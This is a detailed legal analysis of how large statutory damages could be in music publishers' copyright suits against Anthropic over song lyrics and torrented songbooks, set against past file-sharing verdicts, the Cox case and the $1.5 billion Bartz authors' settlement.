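These totals are illustrations rather than forecasts. A jury willing to award $22,500 per song for thirty songs might well hesitate to award the same rate for 20,517. The cases also concerned people listening to music without paying for it, which is quite different from training a language model on lyrics.

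Courts let only the two lowest rates stand. Both are below $30,000, so a jury could apply them to Anthropic without finding that it infringed willfully, and both are well above the roughly $3,000 per book in Anthropic's settlement with authors. If training is fair use and only the 714 torrented songs count, damages would be $6.6 million or $16.1 million at those two rates, and $71.3 million at the *Cox* rate.

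### Three juries for the same 24 songs

Thomas-Rasset used the file-sharing program KaZaA and shared a folder of more than 1,700 music files with other users. The labels sued over 24 of them. According to the Eighth Circuit's *Capitol Records, Inc. v. Jammie Thomas-Rasset* (2012), she testified she had never heard of KaZaA, and an investigator testified she had replaced her hard drive after receiving notice of the infringement.

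The first jury awarded $9,250 per song. The trial judge, Michael Davis, then ordered a second trial because he decided he had given the jurors a faulty instruction about what counts as distributing a song. The labels presented substantially the same evidence, and the new jury awarded $80,000 per song. Davis found that amount shocking and reduced it to $2,250. The labels used their right to reject the reduced award, and a third jury awarded $62,500 per song. Davis cut that to $2,250 as well, this time because he ruled that the Constitution allowed no more.

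The second jury's rate was almost nine times the first jury's, although the songs, the defendant and most of the evidence were the same. Applied to Exhibit B, the first rate gives $190 million and the second gives $1.64 billion. Any prediction for Anthropic based on past rates has to allow for at least that much variation.

On appeal the labels asked only for the first jury's $222,000, because they wanted a ruling on the disputed instruction more than they wanted the money. The Eighth Circuit awarded that amount, so it never decided whether $62,500 or $80,000 per song would have been constitutional. It did not rule on the instruction either.

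### Tenenbaum's $675,000

Joel Tenenbaum shared music from 1999 until at least 2007, despite warnings from his father, his college and record companies. According to the First Circuit's opinion in *Sony BMG Music Entertainment v. Tenenbaum* (Howard, 2013), he lied during discovery and blamed burglars and a foster child, among others. At trial he admitted distributing as many as five thousand songs. The labels sued over thirty, and the First Circuit upheld the jury's award of $22,500 for each.

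The trial judge, Nancy Gertner, cut the award by 90%, to $2,250 per song, the same rate Davis chose for Thomas-Rasset. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, reversed her in 2011 because she had ruled on constitutional grounds without first considering an ordinary reduction. Gertner had retired by then, and a second judge restored the full $675,000, which the First Circuit affirmed.

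Thomas-Rasset and Tenenbaum both gave jurors reason to think they were dishonest, though being individuals who made no money from sharing music ought to have helped them. The publishers may hope jurors will distrust Anthropic too, given their allegation that it concealed its torrenting during the first suit and internal messages such as "zlibrary my beloved".

### The billion-dollar verdict against Cox

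Cox was accused of liability for its customers' copying, not of copying music itself. The customers shared songs over BitTorrent and similar networks in 2013 and 2014, and a company working for the labels sent Cox 163,148 notices about them. Cox considered cutting off a customer only after thirteen notices. Over the period it terminated 32 customers for breaking its rules and more than 600,000 for not paying their bills. Jurors also saw an email in which the head of the team that handled complaints wrote "F the dmca!!!", referring to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which governs such notices. In December 2019 the jury awarded $99,830.29 for each of 10,017 works.

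That odd rate brings the total to within about $15 of $1 billion. The jurors probably agreed on a round total and then divided it by the number of works. If a jury set Anthropic's damages the same way, the length of Exhibit B would matter much less than it does in the publishers' calculation. A $1 billion award spread over 20,517 songs would be about $48,740 each, roughly half the *Cox* rate.

Cox asked the trial judge to reduce the $1 billion award, which its motion called "completely divorced from the trial evidence" (Cox Communications, 2020). Its expert put the profit from the infringement between $376,262 and a fraction of $21.3 million. The award was about 47 times even the full $21.3 million. In *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Inc*, O'Grady (2020) denied the request, holding that jurors could consider much more than the money Cox had made from infringement.

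O'Grady did accept Cox's argument that a recording and the song it contains count as one work. The 10,017 works included both recordings and compositions, and for a song listed in both forms, the jury's rate came to $199,661, more than the law allows for a single work. But O'Grady later refused to lower the count because Cox had not given the jury the evidence it needed to remove the duplicates. Grande, the Texas internet provider, failed to get a similar reduction because it proposed its number too late. Exhibit B lists only compositions, so this duplication shouldn't arise. Anthropic would still be wise to present its evidence about songbooks and late registrations to the jury rather than save it for afterwards.

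The Fourth Circuit (2024), the appeals court for Virginia, threw out the $1 billion award for a reason unrelated to its size. The jury had found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement and had set one amount for the two. Vicarious liability required proof that Cox profited directly from the infringement, and the court rejected that finding because customers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. The jurors had also been told to consider Cox's profits when setting damages, and the judges could not be confident that they would have awarded the same amount without the vicarious finding. The court upheld the finding of willful contributory infringement and ordered a new trial on damages.

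A verdict against Anthropic could fail in the same way. Suppose a jury finds that Anthropic infringed a song both in training and in Claude's answers, and awards $40,000 for it. If an appeals court rejects the finding about answers, it may be unable to tell how much of the $40,000 was based on that finding, and may order a new trial on the amount. The publishers could reduce this risk by asking Lee for a verdict form that makes the jury state an amount for each theory, even though they could collect only one award per song.

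### Why the Supreme Court's ruling for Cox does not protect Anthropic's own copying

There was no second trial on damages, because the Supreme Court ruled on 25 March 2026 that Cox was not liable at all. All nine justices agreed on the result. Seven of them joined an opinion by Justice Clarence Thomas that limits contributory liability to companies that intend people to use their services for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent in two ways, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Significantly Narrows Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026) summarizes:

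- the company induced the infringement, for example by promoting its service as a way to get free music;
- the company provided a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial lawful use.

Cox had done neither. It sold internet access, which has many lawful uses, and it had sent warnings to customers and suspended some accounts. Knowing that particular customers would probably infringe again did not make it liable. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had ruled out other kinds of liability, such as aiding and abetting. Ochoa (2026) makes a related criticism in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. He argues that a company that sells a video recorder has no further contact with the buyer, but an internet provider has a continuing relationship with a customer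 and could end it.

Contributory and vicarious infringement are forms of secondary liability, in which one party answers for copying by another. The publishers' training and torrenting claims against Anthropic allege direct infringement, so the publishers have to prove that they own valid copyrights and that Anthropic copied original parts of the songs. They don't have to prove intent to infringe, although willfulness affects the amount of damages. Because the training claim is for direct infringement, the *Cox* ruling doesn't reduce the 20,517 songs in it. The same applies to any pieces of songbooks that Anthropic uploaded to others while torrenting, because Anthropic would have distributed those pieces itself.

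The ruling matters for two smaller parts of the dispute. One is the contributory claim against Amodei and Mann, which the publishers revised after the ruling and which covers only the 714 songs in Exhibit A. An executive who tells employees to download books from a pirate library does much more than fail to stop them, so the publishers can plausibly call that inducement.

The other is lyrics in Claude's answers. If Lee accepted Anthropic's argument that its users are the direct infringers there, *Cox* would make secondary liability hard to prove. Claude has many lawful uses, and Anthropic could point to its guardrails as Cox pointed to its warnings.

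The justices were also asked, on damages, whether knowing of someone else's infringement is enough to make a company's own liability willful, but they didn't answer. Ochoa infers from the rest of the opinion that such knowledge would no longer be enough for a contributory infringer. Even if he is right, that would not help Anthropic with the training claim, where the issue is what it knew about its own copying.

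*Cox* gives either side little support on the amount of damages. The Fourth Circuit and the Supreme Court both decided the case on grounds other than the amount, so the publishers cannot cite the $1 billion as an award upheld on appeal, and Anthropic cannot say that an appeals court found $99,830 per work excessive. The verdict is still evidence of how much a jury may award against a large company whose conduct it dislikes.

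### Two ways for a judge to cut an award

A judge who thinks a jury's award is far too high can order a remittitur, which gives the copyright owner a choice between a lower amount and a new trial. Davis ordered one after the second *Thomas-Rasset* verdict, and the labels chose a new trial. For a defendant, the main weakness of remittitur is that the next jury may also award a very large sum.

The other limit is the Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause. If an award is large enough to violate it, the judge must reduce the award to an amount the Constitution allows, and a new jury cannot exceed that amount. Courts avoid constitutional questions when they can, so they usually consider remittitur first, as the First Circuit required in *Tenenbaum*.

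### The 1919 test

The constitutional test comes from *St. Louis, I.M. & S. Railway v. Williams*, a dispute over train fares. Arkansas law set maximum fares and let an overcharged passenger collect a penalty of $50 to $300. A railroad overcharged two passengers by 66 cents each, and each won $75. The railroad argued that the penalty was unconstitutionally large.

The Supreme Court disagreed in 1919, even though the $75 was about 114 times the overcharge. It said a penalty set by statute violates due process only if it is so severe that it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable". The penalty didn't have to match the passenger's loss, because a legislature may set the amount according to "the public wrong rather than the private injury", just as it could if the money went to the state.

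Thomas-Rasset and Tenenbaum both asked for the stricter test that the Supreme Court developed for punitive damages in *BMW v. Gore* (1996). Under *Gore*, a court considers how reprehensible the conduct was and compares the award with the harm and with civil penalties for similar conduct. The test would have helped both defendants. Tenenbaum estimated the harm he had caused at $450, the price of thirty albums, which made the jury's award 1,500 times the loss. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Thomas-Rasset in court, estimated her award at well over 4,000 times the actual damages, based on a price of about $2 per song (EFF).

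Both appeals courts refused to apply *Gore*, for much the same reasons. Punitive damages have no fixed upper limit, so a defendant may have no warning of how large they could be, but the Copyright Act sets a range for statutory damages. Comparing the award with the harm makes little sense when Congress created statutory damages for cases in which the harm is hard to measure. And the statutory award is itself the authorized civil penalty, so comparing the two would mean comparing the award with itself.

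The problem with the first point is that a published range of $750 to $150,000 per song is not very informative. Under the statute, someone who downloads 24 songs could owe anything from $18,000 to $3.6 million. The second point seems stronger, but it proves less than the courts suggest. Even when nobody can calculate losses exactly, it may be possible to estimate them within a factor of ten, and a judge could use such an estimate to catch the most extreme awards.

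Under *Williams*, both awards passed easily. The judges noted that Congress had raised the limits in 1999 partly because of online copying, and that the per-song awards were far below the maximum. Howard pointed out that $22,500 was 15% of the maximum for willful infringement and less than the maximum for non-willful infringement. Thomas-Rasset's $9,250 was about 6% of the willful maximum. A $3 billion award against Anthropic would have to average $146,220 per song, or 97% of the willful maximum, so this reasoning would support it much less.

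The Eighth Circuit also rejected Davis's method of finding the constitutional limit. He had tripled the $750 minimum to $2,250, borrowing from laws that allow triple damages. The appeals court said that Congress's choice of that limit in other laws did not make it a constitutional rule for copyright. If Davis's limit had survived and applied in California, it would have capped damages for Exhibit B at $46.2 million.

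Thomas-Rasset argued that if $9,250 per song were constitutional for 24 songs, the labels could have sued over 1,000 songs and collected $9.25 million, which would be plainly excessive. The judges answered that the total matters as well as the rate. They thought a jury faced with 1,000 songs might well choose a lower rate, and said that if a multimillion-dollar award for noncommercial sharing came before them, there would be "time enough to consider it". Anthropic is a commercial defendant, so its case wouldn't be one of noncommercial sharing, but the judges did accept that a rate can be lawful for a few works and unlawful for thousands.

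### ViSalus: a lawful rate and a total of $925 million

The Ninth Circuit developed that point in *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), which binds Lee. ViSalus, a multi-level marketing company, made automated sales calls to people who had not given the consent the law required. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act allows $500 for each such call. A jury found 1,850,440 unlawful calls, so the calculation was:

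1,850,440 calls × $500 = $925,220,000

ViSalus did not dispute that $500 was a constitutional penalty for one call, but argued that the total was not. The trial judge refused to reduce it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Ninth Circuit then held that an aggregate award can violate due process "in certain extreme circumstances" even when the amount per violation is lawful. A judge must decide whether the rate produces a total that is "gravely disproportionate to and unreasonably related to" the violation (Inside Class Actions, 2024). The panel also said that such challenges would rarely succeed, according to a summary on JD Supra.

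The panel pointed to *Six Mexican Workers v. Arizona Citrus Growers*, a 1990 case about farm workers' rights, for guidance. That decision lists several factors, including the amount each plaintiff receives, the total award, how persistent the violations were, how much the defendant was to blame, awards in similar cases, and whether the violations were substantial or merely technical. These factors are closer to the *Gore* approach than anything the First or Eighth Circuit allowed, though they still don't require a particular ratio between the award and the loss.

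The Ninth Circuit threw out the $925 million award and told the trial court to decide whether the total was unconstitutional and, if so, how far to reduce it. A later ruling avoided the question, as Klotz (2024) explains in *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue*. The case established that judges can review the total, but as of Klotz's April 2024 article, it had not produced a reduced figure that Anthropic could use as a benchmark.

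The Ninth Circuit took up the subject again in August 2024 in *Montera v. Premier Nutrition*, a consumer class action. The plaintiffs had sought $91 million in statutory damages, and the trial judge awarded $8.3 million. The appeals court told him to reconsider the award under *Six Mexican Workers* and expressed no view on the right amount. Inside Class Actions observed that he might arrive at $8.3 million again. The plaintiffs' figure is about eleven times the judge's, which suggests that the test leaves a judge wide discretion.

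The differences between Anthropic's case and *ViSalus* would help both sides. The ceiling for Exhibit B is more than three times the *ViSalus* total, even though there are about one-ninetieth as many violations, because the top rate per song is 300 times the rate per call. This difference favors Anthropic. But $500 was the legal minimum per call, so once the *ViSalus* jury had counted the calls, nobody could adjust the total to fit the offense. A copyright jury can make that adjustment. Since the minimum for Exhibit B is only $15.4 million, a $3 billion award would be the jury's choice, and the publishers would say that judges should defer more to that choice than to a total produced by multiplication alone.

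### The award against the publishers' loss

The most obvious objection to a $3 billion award is that the publishers probably lost far less. Their clearest loss is the license fee Anthropic would have paid, and training a general-purpose chatbot on song lyrics has no established price. Universal's licenses with the AI music companies Udio and KLAY would be relevant evidence, but a company that generates music needs songs much more than Anthropic does. The table therefore uses assumed fees and shows how many times larger than the fee an award would be at three rates.

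| Assumed fee per song | Total for 20,517 songs | Award of $9,250 per song | Award of $22,500 per song | Award of $150,000 per song |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $205,170 | 925 times | 2,250 times | 15,000 times |
| $100 | $2.1 million | 93 times | 225 times | 1,500 times |
| $1,000 | $20.5 million | 9 times | 23 times | 150 times |
| $10,000 | $205.2 million | About equal | 2 times | 15 times |

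If a license would have cost $100 per song, the maximum award would be 1,500 times the loss, the same multiple Tenenbaum complained of. If it would have cost $1,000, the award would be 150 times the loss, not far above the 114 times the Supreme Court accepted in *Williams*. On ratios alone, $3 billion is less of an outlier than it first appears.

But the ratio matters less to a judge than it would if the sums were small. A large multiple of 66 cents is still only $75, and a penalty has to be big enough to make a lawsuit worth bringing. That reason doesn't apply when the total reaches hundreds of millions of dollars, because the publishers would have a strong incentive to sue over 20,517 songs even at a small fraction of the top rate.

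The publishers can answer that the missing license fee is only part of the market harm they allege. The labels won on a similar argument in the file-sharing cases, where they showed that industry revenue had fallen by half between 1999 and 2006 and attributed the fall to piracy. The Eighth Circuit cited that evidence when it upheld the award against one woman. The publishers would need comparable evidence about AI, and Universal's reassuring statement to its investors will make that harm harder to show.

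To reach $3 billion, a jury would have to award close to the maximum for nearly every song on Exhibit B, from "Sweet Caroline" to titles that few people have heard of. Such a verdict would be hard to defend as a considered judgment about each work.

### Deterring a company of Anthropic's size

The publishers' best argument for a very large award is deterrence. Jurors may consider the need to discourage future infringement, and an amount that would ruin an individual may be trivial to a company. In the complaint, the publishers cite a reported valuation of $350 billion for Anthropic. An award at the *Thomas-Rasset* rate would be about 0.05% of that, one at the *Tenenbaum* rate about 0.13%, and the full $3.08 billion under 1%. The valuation dates from January 2026, and a jury would hear a more recent one. If it were twice as high, each percentage would halve.

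*Cox* suggests that jurors may hear this kind of argument. The labels urged them to consider Cox's total profits, which were in the billions, while Cox argued that only its profits from infringing customers mattered. O'Grady sided with the labels when he refused to cut the award. He described Cox as part of a group with $20 billion in annual revenue, so the $1 billion award was about 5% of that.

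A business deciding whether to pay for a license compares the license's price with the expected cost of being sued, so the company's size doesn't by itself show what it takes to deter it. If licenses for all 20,517 songs would have cost $20.5 million, and an infringer had a one-in-ten chance of being caught and losing, an award of $205 million would remove the incentive to copy without paying, whether the company was worth $5 billion or $350 billion. At that license price, $3.08 billion would be necessary only if the chance were about one in 150.

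That estimate seems too low for training. Many copyright owners suspected AI companies of training on their work and sued, and Anthropic openly argues that it was allowed to train on it. A low estimate is easier to justify for torrenting, which came to light in someone else's case, but that claim covers only 714 songs.

The publishers could object that the license fee understates what Anthropic gained. Copying first saved the company months or years of negotiation while its valuation rose from about $5 billion to $350 billion, and Amodei's remark about wanting to avoid a "slog" suggests time mattered to him. This is the strongest connection between the valuation and the award, but lyrics are a very small part of what Claude learned from. Anthropic could probably have released its models on schedule without them, so little of the rise in value can have come from the publishers' songs.

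Anthropic's size also has a mixed effect on the constitutional question. A $925 million award could destroy a company like ViSalus, whereas Anthropic would struggle to show that a payment of under 1% of its value was oppressive. But under *Williams*, courts compare the penalty with the offense, not with the defendant's ability to pay. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that a defendant's wealth cannot justify an otherwise unconstitutional punitive damages award. Courts have declined to apply the rest of the *State Farm* test to statutory damages, but Lee could reasonably adopt this principle because it does not depend on a comparison with actual harm.

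The need for deterrence also depends on the other penalties Anthropic faces. BMG, Sony and Warner have brought similar claims at the same maximum rate, and Anthropic has already agreed to pay book authors $1.5 billion over downloads from the same pirate libraries. A judge reviewing a $3 billion award could ask how much more deterrence the company needs.

### What would probably survive review

A high award is possible in the Ninth Circuit. In 2001 the court upheld the jury's award of $72,000 per work in *Feltner*. At that rate, 20,517 songs would come to about $1.48 billion. But *Feltner* involved only 440 television programs, and the court decided it two decades before *ViSalus*.

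An award of $3 billion would probably not survive in full. It would be far larger than any award discussed here, it would rest mainly on training that at least two federal judges have found lawful in other cases, and the publishers would have trouble showing losses anywhere near that large. Lee could order a remittitur before reaching any constitutional question. The publishers would then have to accept her lower figure or, like the labels in *Thomas-Rasset*, go before another jury.

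An award at the *Tenenbaum* rate would total $461.6 million and be much easier to defend. The rate is within the ordinary range, and a court has upheld it against a student who made no money from his copying. Anthropic's best argument would be that the number of songs makes the total excessive, but under *ViSalus* it would have to show that the total was one of the rare extreme cases.

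## The authors' settlement: $1.5 billion in Bartz v. Anthropic

The publishers' torrenting claim concerns files that Anthropic downloaded from the pirate libraries LibGen and PiLiMi. Authors sued over the same downloads in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,109 for each of 482,460 books. At that rate, the publishers would receive about $63.8 million for the 20,517 songs in Exhibit B and about $2.2 million for the 714 songs in Exhibit A.

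The rate is a reasonable starting point for the torrented songs but a poorer guide to Exhibit B, because the two sides agreed on it after a judge had held that Anthropic's training on books was lawful.

### Alsup's three answers on fair use

The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. Anthropic argued that it had copied their books only for training, and that this was fair use. In his June 2025 *Order on Fair Use*, Judge Alsup considered three uses separately and found that two were fair and one was not.

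Alsup held that training was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". The authors had complained that Claude would help people write competing books, which Alsup compared to complaining that schools teach children to write well. He also held that copyright does not entitle authors to a market in training licenses. The music publishers make versions of both arguments, but they also allege that Claude reproduces their lyrics. The authors did not allege infringing outputs, and Alsup wrote that such outputs would have made theirs "a different case".

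Alsup also ruled that scanning the printed books Anthropic had bought was fair use, because each digital copy replaced a paper one that Anthropic destroyed. But he did not extend fair use to the library of pirated books. Anthropic could have bought those books, it kept them even after deciding not to train on them, and each pirated copy took the place of a sale.

### From seven million files to 482,460 books

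On 17 July 2025 Alsup allowed the authors to represent other owners in a class action. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) limited the class to owners of books that met these conditions:

- Anthropic had downloaded the book from LibGen or PiLiMi.
- The book had an ISBN, the standard number for published books, or an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent.
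- Someone had registered it with the Copyright Office within five years of publication.
- The registration came before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication.

The last condition ensured that every book in the class qualified for statutory damages. Alsup excluded Books3, a smaller pirate collection of 196,640 files that Anthropic had downloaded earlier, from the class because many of the filenames lacked enough information to identify the book.

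Anthropic objected that it could face "ruinous statutory damages", which its lawyers calculated as $150,000 for each of five million books. That comes to $750 billion. Alsup replied that Ninth Circuit precedent does not let a judge refuse a class action because the potential liability is enormous. Otherwise, he reasoned, the more a company copied, the safer it would be from suit. Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review his decision to allow the class action, saying it could face "hundreds of billions of dollars in statutory damages", as Law360 reported.

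The authors' lawyers built the list of works in the class from about seven million files that Anthropic gave them, according to *Search Tips for Works List Lookup* on the official settlement website. The final list had 482,460 works, about 6.9% of the number of files. Many files were duplicates or not books, and many of the real books had no US registration, Publishers Weekly reported. The Authors Guild also cites the ISBN requirement as a reason for the smaller number.

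The music publishers should not expect a reduction on that scale, because they chose the songs on their lists and allege that all are registered. The authors' lawyers started with whatever the pirate libraries contained.

At the top rate, the ceiling for the class was:

482,460 works × $150,000 = $72,369,000,000

Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* describes the background to the deal as a theoretical liability of more than $70 billion and a trial date in December 2025. That liability is more than 23 times the ceiling for Exhibit B. The two sides signed a term sheet in August.

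### The price and the payments

| Rate per book | What the rate is | Total for 482,460 books |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $361.8 million |
| $3,109 | Settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Maximum without willfulness | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for willful infringement | $72.4 billion |

The settlement rate is about four times the ordinary minimum and 2% of the maximum. Several authors objected that it was too low. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Alsup, overruled them on 20 July 2026 in her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California). She reasoned that the authors could have lost at trial and received nothing, and that a court might have found a verdict of several billion dollars unconstitutionally large. She also quoted Alsup's remark that $750 is the most common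 award in copyright cases.

Owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed books by April 2026. Anthropic gets no money back for unclaimed books, and it has to destroy the pirated files unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. The class's lawyers first asked for $300 million in fees, then lowered the request to $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín allowed $101.6 million.

Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reported several appeals against the approval, but they evidently did not stop the first payments. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* says these were due in the week of 23 November 2026, at $2,203.56 per book. That is about 70% of the full amount, which would be roughly $3,150. The lawyers' fees barely reduce the payment per book because owners who filed claims also share the money for unclaimed books.

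At the beginning of December, owners with undisputed claims were receiving most of their money. The rest depends on Anthropic's last deposit, due within 30 days of its initial public offering. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) dates the offering to 19 November and puts the deposit at $450 million plus interest, due around 19 December.

### What Anthropic got for the money

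The settlement released more than the piracy claims. Class members gave up all their claims over what Alsup called "past AI inputs", which include copying the listed books for training before 25 August 2025. They kept their claims over Claude's answers and over anything Anthropic did from that date. Many accounts, including Faisal's, say that the settlement paid for piracy and not for training, which is a fair description of what the authors had left to take to trial but not of everything they released.

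Because Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on training, the training claims were worth only what the authors might have gained from an appeal. Most of the $3,109 per work was therefore probably for the pirated copies.

A songbook could be on the list if it had an ISBN and a timely registration. But the class consists of people who own the right to copy a listed book, and a music publisher that owns one song usually doesn't own the whole songbook. The settlement therefore probably didn't release the publishers' claims over most of the 714 torrented songs.

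### The case for using the same rate

It is hard to find a closer comparison for the songs in Exhibit A than the *Bartz* settlement. The defendant and the downloads are the same, and much of the evidence about what Anthropic's staff knew comes from that case. The law sets the same range of statutory damages for a song as for a book. The settling parties were also well informed, since they had exchanged extensive evidence before agreeing on a price.

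Anthropic can add that copyright owners overwhelmingly accepted the deal. They include large companies such as Wizards of the Coast, the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons. Faisal reported that the company's share is about $1.2 million for roughly 400 books it owns outright, and that it is passing the money on to the writers.

One could also argue that $3,109 is too much for a song. If Anthropic torrented a songbook containing 100 of the publishers' songs, the settlement rate would give the publishers about $311,000 for one file, a hundred times what the owners of a novel received. The law allows this if each song counts as a separate work, but a jury might still award less for one page of words and music than for a whole book.

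The court appointed two firms, Lieff Cabraser and Susman Godfrey, to represent the class in *Bartz*. The music publishers' firm, Oppenheim + Zebrak, helped to coordinate with book publishers, so it knew the case well but did not lead it. Some press reports overstated its role by saying that it had brought *Bartz*, which would suggest that the music publishers' lawyers had already accepted the settlement's price for the downloads.

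### The case against

The main difference is that Exhibit B concerns training. If Judge Lee agrees with Alsup, the publishers are owed nothing for training on those songs, and $63.8 million is far too high. If she disagrees, the publishers will have won an issue the authors had lost before they settled, and could reasonably demand more than $3,109 per song.

The size of the class probably also kept the rate down. Alsup put Anthropic's annual revenue at more than $1 billion in June 2025, so the settlement was comparable to a year's revenue. At ten times the rate, Anthropic would have owed the authors $15 billion, which it might not have been able to pay. That higher rate would cost it $638 million for Exhibit B and $22 million for Exhibit A. An owner with fewer works can ask for a higher rate without threatening the company's survival.

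The class also risked losing its certification. The Ninth Circuit had yet to decide whether to review Alsup's certification order, and if it had reversed him, most owners would have been left to sue alone. Alsup saw "no serious prospect" of that happening. Many of the owners would never have sued on their own, so any payment was better than what they could otherwise expect. The publishers don't face this risk because they are suing in their own names, and they have paid for litigation against Anthropic since 2023.

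The music publishers' suit also includes claims over Claude's answers, a type of claim the authors did not give up in their settlement. If Anthropic settled with the publishers, it would want them to release those claims too, and would presumably have to pay something for that.

The $3,109 rate will probably matter more in negotiations than at trial. Anthropic denied wrongdoing, and the settlement creates no binding precedent, as the Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement FAQ* points out. Federal evidence rules generally prevent a party from using a settlement to prove what a disputed claim is worth, and courts often apply them to settlements with other claimants. A jury deciding the publishers' damages may therefore never hear the rate.

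### Why a large publisher might sue on its own

The music publishers could not use the class settlement for most of the songs in their suit, because a song has no ISBN of its own and the class did not cover lyrics copied from websites. An owner that qualified for a class settlement might still prefer a separate suit if it had enough works and money.

Suppose an owner can take $3,109 per work now or go to trial. The table shows the chance of winning at which both choices are worth the same on average, ignoring legal costs and delay.

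| Award per work after a win | Chance of winning needed to match $3,109 |
|---|---|
| $750, the ordinary minimum | Even certain victory would be worth less |
| $9,250, the *Thomas-Rasset* rate | 34% |
| $22,500, the *Tenenbaum* rate | 14% |
| $150,000, the maximum | 2% |

A copyright owner should therefore prefer a trial if it expects a jury to award anywhere near the file-sharing rates, even if it thinks it will probably lose, and should settle if it expects an award close to the minimum.

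Owners with many works can cover the legal costs of a suit more easily. The class's lawyers valued their time, including work still to come, at $27.1 million at ordinary hourly rates. If the publishers spent a similar amount and recovered $3,109 per song, Exhibit A's songs would bring in about a twelfth of that amount and Exhibit B's more than twice it. A court can order a losing infringer to pay the owner's legal fees, but owners can't count on that. Legal costs may be another reason the publishers sued over training and torrenting together.

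A copyright owner that sues separately can also negotiate its own terms, while a class member can only accept a settlement, object to it or leave the class. Some authors in *Bartz* wanted licensing schemes for their books or credit in Claude's answers, and Martínez-Olguín told them such requests went beyond the settlement. A music publisher with its own case can insist that any deal include a license for future models, which may be worth more to it than damages for past conduct.

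### Authors who opted out

Class members could keep their right to sue by opting out, and 350 validly did so before the deadline, covering 1,802 books. They gave up a total of about $5.6 million at the settlement rate. The maximum statutory damages for their books are $270.3 million.

In December 2025 the journalist John Carreyrou and five other writers filed their own suit against Anthropic and five other AI companies over pirated books, without asking to represent a class. They complained that the *Bartz* settlement gave authors only about 2% of the statutory maximum. Faisal reported that another group of authors sued six AI companies, including Anthropic, over the same pirate libraries in late November 2026. They did not need to opt out of the settlement if their books were never on its list, because the release covers only listed works.

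The average opt-out covered about five books, worth roughly $16,000 under the settlement, which would not pay for much of a federal lawsuit. Most of these owners will probably have to share lawyers and costs with others, as Carreyrou's group did, to seek more from a jury.

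## Is it among the largest copyright cases outside class actions?

On the day the publishers filed their second suit, they told Music Business Worldwide they believed it would be "one of the largest (if not the single-largest)" US copyright cases outside class actions. "One of the largest" is fair, but "single-largest" was already doubtful in January 2026, because Oracle had once sought about $9 billion from Google. Record labels have since filed two suits with higher maximum damages than the publishers' $3.08 billion.

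The publishers had to leave out class actions because of *Bartz*, where the authors' class had a ceiling of $72.4 billion.

### Money sought, works listed and money paid

The size of a copyright case can be measured by the money at stake, the number of works, or what the defendant finally pays. The table compares the publishers' suit with other individual suits. Owners who rely on statutory damages can recover at most $150,000 for each listed work.

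| Suit and year filed | Works listed | Sum sought or ceiling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viacom v. YouTube, 2007 | Tens of thousands of video clips | At least $1 billion | Settled in 2014, reportedly without payment |
| Oracle v. Google, 2010 | One software platform | About $9 billion | Fair use, so nothing owed |
| Labels and publishers v. Cox, 2018 | 10,017 | $1.5 billion | $1 billion verdict overturned |
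| Labels v. Internet Archive, 2023 | 2,749 at first | $412 million at first, later about $621 million | Settled in 2025 on undisclosed terms |
| Concord, Universal and ABKCO v. Anthropic, January 2026 | 20,517 to 21,231 | $3.08 to $3.18 billion | Pending |
| Sony v. Udio, July 2026 | 30,117 | $4.52 billion | Pending |
| Sony and Warner v. Anthropic, August 2026 | "Tens of thousands" | $3 billion if the list has 20,000 songs | Pending |
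| Universal and Sony v. Suno, September 2026 | 60,202 | $9.03 billion | Pending |

Oracle sued Google for copying about 11,500 lines of code from Java, a programming platform, into the Android phone system. In 2016 its damages expert estimated roughly $9 billion, nearly all of it profit that Google had allegedly made from the copying. The jury found fair use before it reached damages. An appeals court disagreed, but the Supreme Court ruled for Google in 2021. Oracle had claimed actual damages and profits because a single award of statutory damages for one platform would have been trivial. Its $9 billion was an expert's estimate, which Google disputed, whereas the publishers' $3.08 billion is the legal maximum per work multiplied by the number of works they listed. The publishers' statement was about size, and Oracle's claim was about three times as large, though the different methods arguably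 make the two sums hard to compare.

The suits against YouTube and the Internet Archive were smaller. Viacom, which owned television channels and a film studio, accused YouTube of showing its programs without permission. Labels including Universal, Sony and Concord sued the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, for putting recordings from old 78 rpm discs online.

The publishers' suit had a stronger claim to being among the largest in January when measured by the number of works. Exhibit B was about twice as long as the list in *Cox*. Some copyright owners have alleged copying on a far greater scale without listing every work. For example, Getty Images accused the image generator company Stability AI in 2023 of copying more than 12 million photographs but listed only several thousand. The publishers' suit may well have had the longest list of any individual copyright case when they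 filed it, though that would be difficult to prove.

Nobody has paid anything in the publishers' suit, so it cannot yet be ranked by money paid. Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026) calls the $1.5 billion *Bartz* deal, which resolved a class action, the largest copyright settlement in US history. Individual suits have produced much less. In *Oracle v. SAP*, a California jury awarded Oracle $1.3 billion in 2010 over copied software, but the judge rejected that amount, and SAP agreed in 2014 to pay about $357 million.

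### The labels' suits against Udio and Suno

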